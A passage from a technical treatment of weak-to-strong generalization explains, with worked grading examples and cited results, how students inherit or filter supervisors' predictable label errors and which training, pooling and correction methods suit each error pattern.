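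Measured by γ, errors that depended on the input did no more damage than random ones, unlike in Xu and colleagues' results on tissue and skin. But γ describes how fast the error falls, not how low it is at a given number of labels. The weak labels were also much more accurate than BiomedCLIP's, and the smallest set of clean labels had 2,000 examples. Neither study ran both training methods on the same labels, so the method may not be the only reason their results differ.

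Robinson and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect it. Their proof assumes that some model could predict the weak labels exactly from the input, and it adds an error term to the guarantee if no model can. A supervisor that always gives the same photograph the same label meets this condition, however often it is wrong. Labels with random errors don't meet it, because nothing in a photograph shows whether the researchers replaced its label.

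## Choosing supervisors and training methods when errors are predictable

A developer can often choose among several weak supervisors and several ways to train on their labels. A less accurate supervisor can produce a better student than a more accurate one, because a student only picks up the errors it is able to learn.

### What a linear student inherits

The theory is clearest when labels are numbers and the student minimises its squared error. Suppose a grader gives each exam answer a mark out of 20, and the student sees only the typed text. The grader adds a point for neat handwriting and takes one off for untidy handwriting, then adds a point for a long answer and takes one off for a short one. If half the answers are neat, half are long, and neatness is unrelated to length, the grader's mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. The student can see length, so it learns that habit. It can't see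 handwriting, so those errors average out, and its mean squared error is 1.

A linear student predicts a weighted sum of fixed features. For such a student, any supervisor's error splits into a part that the student's features can represent, which it inherits, and a remainder, which it filters out. With unlimited labels,

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A

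where A is the error the student would still have after training on unlimited clean labels. The student beats its supervisor whenever the filtered part is larger than A.

In 2024, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version for any student whose possible predictions form a convex set, meaning that the student can also produce any blend of two predictions it can make. Training only the last layer of a network meets this condition. If the student can also represent the truth exactly, then

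student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. In the grading example it is 1, the part due to handwriting.

The proof uses a form of Pythagoras' theorem. Training finds the point in the student's set that is closest to the supervisor. The truth is also in that set, so moving from the student's solution towards the truth can't reduce the distance to the supervisor. So the angle at the student's solution is at least 90 degrees, and the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

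Charikar and colleagues tested this by predicting molecular properties such as solubility. The student used features from a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors used two-layer networks of eight sizes. On three datasets, the student's gain was close to its misfit.

The result also gives a rule for choosing between supervisors, which is to pick the one with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit. On one dataset, this rule picked the supervisor with the best student, whose error was 1.07 compared with 1.12 to 1.24 for the others. Further down the ranking, the rule put three neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. All eight students had errors above the limit predicted by the result, which can happen when a student has finite data or can't represent the truth exactly.

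The rule saves less work than it might seem to. The developer has to train a student on each supervisor's labels to measure the misfit, and needs clean labels to measure each supervisor's error. The developer could use the same clean labels to measure the students' errors directly.

A large misfit can also mean that the student has lost accuracy. In a synthetic experiment, Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one that supervised it, and it lost more accuracy the more it disagreed with its supervisor.

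Some students can reduce their supervisor's errors even when their features can represent those errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. A supervisor with too small a penalty fits some of the noise in its own training data, and a student with a better penalty can correct some of the resulting error.

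None of these formulas carries over directly to yes-or-no labels and the log loss. Charikar and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover classification, which is the task in most of the language-model experiments in earlier sections.

### Equal errors and different students

*Accuracy Is Not Value* gives a small example of how misleading a supervisor's error can be. In two cases, the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5, and the error that remains after training on clean labels, A, is 2. The errors point in two directions, but the student can represent only one of them.

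| | Supervisors' error | Inherited part | Filtered part | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger errors outside the student's reach | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Larger errors within its reach | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Training improves on the supervisors in the first case and makes things worse in the second. In general, knowing how the supervisors' errors correlate isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. The paper proves that, if the student's features and the space outside them are both large enough, the same correlations are compatible with any student error from A up to A plus the supervisors' full combined error.

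Choosing the more accurate supervisor can therefore produce a worse student. Suppose one grader has a squared error of 10, of which 9.9 comes from handwriting and 0.1 from length, and another has a squared error of 1, all from length. A developer who looks only at accuracy would pick the second grader. But a student that reads only typed text can't learn the handwriting errors, so it would end up with an error of 0.1 from the first grader's labels and 1 from the second's.

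In the paper's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. All the paper's experiments are synthetic, and it does not establish how often ranking supervisors by accuracy and ranking them by value give different results in practice.

Xu and colleagues tested four prompt wordings for skin lesions, and two of them gave BiomedCLIP almost the same AUC, 0.539 and 0.543. When added to 100 clean labels, the first wording's labels lowered the student's AUC by 0.054, the loss described earlier, while the second's raised it by 0.020. Xu and colleagues consider effects of this size to be within the variation between runs, so this is only weak evidence that labels from supervisors with similar AUCs can affect a student differently. The best wording, a longer clinical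 description, gave BiomedCLIP an AUC of 0.671, and its labels raised the student's by 0.120.

### Why unlabelled data can't always settle the choice

The inherited part of an error depends on the truth, which the developer doesn't know. *Accuracy Is Not Value* shows with two supervisors how much this matters. Each input has three features, u, z and v. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and the student can use u and z but not v. The supervisors' labels are

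g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v

and the truth is either u/2 + v or its exact opposite, −u/2 − v. The developer sees the same inputs and the same weak labels in both cases.

If the developer weights supervisor 1 by t and supervisor 2 by 1 − t, the student learns (4t − 2)u + z. Its squared error is 2 + (4t − 2.5)² if the truth is u/2 + v, and 2 + (4t − 1.5)² if it is the opposite. No choice of t can remove the 2, because half of it comes from z, which both supervisors wrongly include, and half from v, which the student can't use.

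| Training labels | Student's error if the truth is u/2 + v | Student's error if the truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 only | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 only | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Equal mix | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 5/8 supervisor 1, 3/8 supervisor 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3/8 supervisor 1, 5/8 supervisor 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Clean labels | 1 | 1 |

Without clean labels, the developer's safest choice is the equal mix, which is 0.25 worse than the best mix in either case. No method that uses only the unlabelled inputs and the weak labels can guarantee a smaller gap, however many examples it has.

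The example also shows that a student's gain over its supervisor is a poor way to choose between supervisors. If the truth is u/2 + v, supervisor 1 has an error of 3.25, and its student does worse. Supervisor 2 has an error of 11.25, and its student's error is three points lower, but that is still nearly twice the error of supervisor 1's student. PGR also ranks the supervisors in the wrong order, at about −44% for supervisor 1 and 29% for supervisor 2.

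A few clean labels are enough to improve on the equal mix. The developer needs to estimate only the coefficient of u in the truth, by multiplying each clean label by its example's u and averaging the results. If the estimate is c, the weight on supervisor 1 should be 1/2 + c/4. With n clean labels, the student's error is on average 1/n above that of the best mix. This excess is 0.2 with five labels, compared with 0.25 for the equal mix, and 0.01 with 100 labels.

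More generally, *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that with m supervisors the average excess is at most

(m − 1)v² / n

where v² is an upper limit on the average squared size of a clean label at any input. The number of features the student uses doesn't appear in the formula, because the developer is estimating at most m − 1 numbers rather than a weight for every feature. When clean labels are scarce, they can therefore be worth more for choosing between supervisors than for training. That advantage ends as clean labels accumulate. In the example, no mix of the two supervisors brings the student's error below 2, while enough clean labels bring it to 1.

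A random sample of examples chosen for clean labelling may also miss rare inputs on which the supervisors disagree. Choosing examples where they disagree covers these inputs sooner, but it can't reveal errors the supervisors share.

### Pooling several supervisors

Suppose five graders each reverse all the marks in a different one of an exam's five subjects. A student trained on one grader's marks never gets past 80% accuracy. Suppose the developer instead gives each answer to one of the five graders at random and doesn't tell the student who marked it. Each answer then has a 20% chance of a wrong mark, whatever its subject, and nothing in the answer shows whether its mark is wrong. The errors are now random for this student, and naive training approaches 100% accuracy with no more labels than before. Having all five graders mark every answer and taking the majority gives perfect labels,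 but requires five times as much grading.

Pooling works here because no kind of answer has a majority of wrong marks. If three of the five graders reverse geometry and the other two make no mistakes, the pooled labels are 88% accurate instead of 80%. But 60% of the geometry marks are wrong, so the student learns to get all of geometry wrong and again scores only 80%, which is worse than a student trained on the less accurate labels from five graders with separate weaknesses.

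For numerical labels, averaging m supervisors with equally large errors and a correlation of ρ between them leaves a share

(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

of one supervisor's squared error. If ρ is 0.5, ten supervisors still leave 55% of it, and no number of supervisors gets below half. With a linear student, the correlation that counts is between the parts it inherits. Graders who all dislike untidy handwriting but have unrelated prejudices about the text are as useful to a student that reads typed answers as graders with nothing in common.

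Dawid and Skene's 1979 model is the classic way to combine labels from labellers of unknown reliability. It gives each labeller a separate confusion matrix and assumes that, once the true class is fixed, the labellers' errors are independent. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses that guess to estimate each labeller's matrix. It then uses the matrices to make a better guess, giving more weight to reliable labellers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

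Agreement between labellers can reveal their accuracy without any clean labels. On a balanced yes-or-no task with evenly split errors, let b be twice a labeller's accuracy minus one. For two labellers with independent errors, twice their rate of agreement minus one equals the product of their b values. Suppose three labellers agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of examples, for the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

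b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

which makes b₁ 0.8 and labeller 1's accuracy 90%. The same steps give 80% and 70% for the other two. The calculation assumes that each labeller does better than chance.

Shared errors can make this method rank graders in the wrong order. Suppose two graders both reverse the labels on geometry questions and a third is always right. The first two agree with each other every time and with the third on 80% of answers, so the products are 1, 0.6 and 0.6. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for each faulty grader and 80% for the perfect one.

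Any method based on disagreement has the same limitation. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that disagreements reveal how each supervisor's error differs from the group's average error, but not the average error itself, which can change which weights are best. The paper finds one favourable case, which resembles Dawid and Skene's. It needs at least three supervisors, and each supervisor's errors must be uncorrelated with the predictions of students trained on the others. Unlabelled data then determine everything needed to choose the weights except one overall scale. The developer can estimate that scale from clean labels, and the number required doesn't grow with the number of supervisors. But the developer can't confirm from unlabelled data that the errors meet the correlation condition.

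Language models are unlikely to make independent errors, given the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found. A developer who adds supervisors should therefore look for ones that fail on different inputs, even if they are less accurate.

### Correcting for the confusion matrix

If the developer has only one supervisor, the remaining option is to change the training. Patrini and colleagues (2017) described two ways to use a confusion matrix for this. In forward correction, the student predicts the true answer, and the training process converts that prediction into a prediction of the weak label. If the student gives an answer a probability q of being correct, the predicted chance of the label "correct" is

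q × P("correct" | correct) + (1 − q) × P("correct" | wrong)

and training compares this figure with the labels.

Suppose a lenient grader passes every correct answer and a random 60% of the wrong ones. Naive training produces a student that passes everything, because even wrong answers usually get the label "correct". With forward correction, the predicted chance of that label is q + 0.6(1 − q), where q is the student's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Wrong answers get that label 60% of the time, which fits q = 0, so the student learns to fail them. Forward correction would also correct for the supervisor who misread the instructions and reversed every label.

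Backward correction changes the loss instead. If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, the loss for a label "correct" becomes

(0.8 × loss if the answer is correct − 0.2 × loss if it is wrong) / 0.6

Averaged over the random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss the student would have had with clean labels. The correction divides by 1 − 2η, so it increasingly magnifies every chance imbalance in the labels as the error rate η approaches 50%.

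Both methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, so they can't help with the grader who reverses geometry. This grader has the same confusion matrix as the clumsy one, so the corrected probability of the label "correct" lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A correct geometry answer never gets that label, so the student fits the labels best by setting q to zero, which is the same mistake as before.

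A developer with enough clean labels in each subject can solve the problem by estimating a separate matrix for each. The geometry matrix is then a complete reversal, and the correction recovers every mark. Separate matrices for long and short answers don't help with the grader who goes by length, because that grader gives every answer in a group the same label.

Wei and colleagues compared human labels with synthetic labels that had the same matrix and found that one matrix does not fully describe human errors. A correction based on that matrix would treat both sets of labels identically.

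Knowing the matrix exactly may not be enough, and Feng and colleagues set out to explain why correction can fail even under ideal conditions. Memorisation is one possible cause. For a single label "correct", the forward-corrected loss is still lowest at q = 1, so a network that fits each example separately will learn each wrong label just as it would without the correction.

### Noise-robust losses

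Other methods try to give less weight to labels that are probably wrong, without a model of the errors. The log loss does the opposite. When the student gives a label a probability p, the loss changes with p at a rate of 1/p, so a label the student considers very unlikely has a very strong influence on training. Generalised cross-entropy replaces the log loss with

(1 − p^k) / k

where k is between 0 and 1. Its rate of change is p^(k − 1). With k = 0.7, a label to which the student gives a probability of 1% has a rate of about 4, compared with 100 under the log loss. Co-teaching trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network picks out the examples whose labels it finds easiest to fit, and the other network trains on those.

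Both methods rely on the student fitting correct labels more easily than wrong ones. That is reasonable for random errors, at least until the student starts to memorise them. Predictable errors follow a pattern, and once the student has learned it, a wrong label fits as well as a correct one. If a few clean geometry marks sit among thousands of reversed ones, the clean marks look unusual, and these methods may discard them.

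Burns and colleagues found that noise-robust losses did not help their students. Xu and colleagues got a more favourable result on skin lesions, where they mixed 5,000 labels from BiomedCLIP with varying numbers of clean labels. The table gives the students' AUC.

| Training method | 10 clean labels | 100 clean labels | 500 clean labels | 1,000 clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
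| Generalised cross-entropy | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.660 | 0.731 |
| Co-teaching | 0.554 | 0.605 | 0.720 | 0.755 |
| Clean labels only | 0.555 | 0.656 | 0.812 | 0.854 |

With 1,000 clean labels, the two methods gained 0.11 and 0.13 over the ordinary loss. Xu and colleagues attribute these gains to the clean labels, which they say gave the student evidence against the weak labels that conflicted with them. Burns and colleagues' students had no clean labels to provide this evidence.

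The size of the gain is doubtful, though. In their main results, Xu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.733, not 0.624, for ordinary training with 1,000 clean labels and 5,000 weak ones. Compared with 0.733, generalised cross-entropy gains nothing and co-teaching gains about 0.02. The paper doesn't explain why the two figures for ordinary training differ.

Neither robust loss was the best choice at any number of clean labels in this experiment. Ordinary training on the mixture did better before the crossover, and leaving out the weak labels did better after it. Robust losses may still be useful to a developer who can't tell which side of the crossover a task is on, because they reduce the damage from keeping weak labels too long.

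### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' most successful method on the language tasks gives weight to the student's own answers. Its loss is

(1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is the cross-entropy, which for a definite label is the log loss. The student's "own answer" is its current probability rounded to yes or no. The researchers set the threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes". Over the first fifth of training, they raised α from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

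The two terms together act like a single target that blends the weak label with the student's answer. Suppose the weak label is "yes" but the student leans towards "no". Naive training pulls the student's probability of "yes" towards 1. The blended target is 0.5 when α is 0.5, and 0.25 when α is 0.75. For the largest students, the target therefore stays on the student's side even when the supervisor is certain. Early in training, while α is still small, the weak labels show the student what the task is. Later, they have much less influence on its answers, so the student copies fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

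With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the damage from training too long. Stopping when the student did best on the true answers added 15 points of PGR under naive training, but only about five with the confidence loss. In a few settings, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

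The confidence loss helped mainly when the student was much larger than the supervisor. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive training, and on some datasets it made little difference or did harm. It also made little difference in EleutherAI's replication, which fits this pattern because the student had only 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor.

The confidence loss works if the student's early answers are mostly right where the supervisor is wrong. It adds no information about the truth to what naive training has, so it can't distinguish a student that rightly doubts its labels from one that is confidently wrong. If the student already has a mistaken belief that the supervisor's labels would have corrected, the loss preserves that belief. It also preserves the supervisor's errors if the student learns them before α has risen. Students in the prompt-length experiment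 learned their supervisor's errors unusually early. They might learn a simple human habit, such as favouring long answers, just as quickly, and the confidence loss would then reinforce it.

Despite this risk, when Goel and colleagues trained students with a loss of this kind, the students still seemed to gain some knowledge from their supervisors. The rounding threshold is another problem, because it suits tasks with equal numbers of yes and no answers. If 95% of exam answers are correct, a rule that counts half of each batch as "wrong" will push the student towards rejecting many correct answers.

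Burns and colleagues also tried training in smaller steps. A small model labels examples for a slightly larger one, which labels examples for a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. With two models in between, this improved results on chess puzzles, where naive training had worked well for small gaps between supervisor and student but badly for large ones. It brought only small improvements in early tests on the language tasks and none on the reward-model comparisons. Each step can filter out only the errors that the next student fails to learn, so an error that every model in the chain easily learns will reach the last one.

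Making the labels harder to imitate is not enough by itself, as Burns and colleagues found when they added random noise to them.

### Matching the method to the errors

| What the audit finds | Suitable method | Clean labels needed for training or correction |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are random | Naive training, stopped before the student memorises individual labels | A few, to decide when to stop |
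| Several supervisors fail on different inputs | Pool their labels, with each example going to a random supervisor | None |
| Several supervisors fail on the same inputs | Find a supervisor with different errors | Enough to choose between supervisors |
| Errors depend only on the true class | Confusion-matrix correction | Enough to estimate one matrix |
| Errors follow a known feature, and labels still depend on the truth within each group | A separate matrix for each group, or a second model that learns from clean labels when to override the first | Some in every group |
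| Within each group, labels don't depend on the truth | Replace the supervisor or train on clean labels | Enough to learn the task |
| A much larger student learns the task before it learns the errors | Confidence loss or early stopping | A few, to check that the student's own answers are right |
| A student trained on clean labels alone already does better | Leave out the weak labels | Those already in use |
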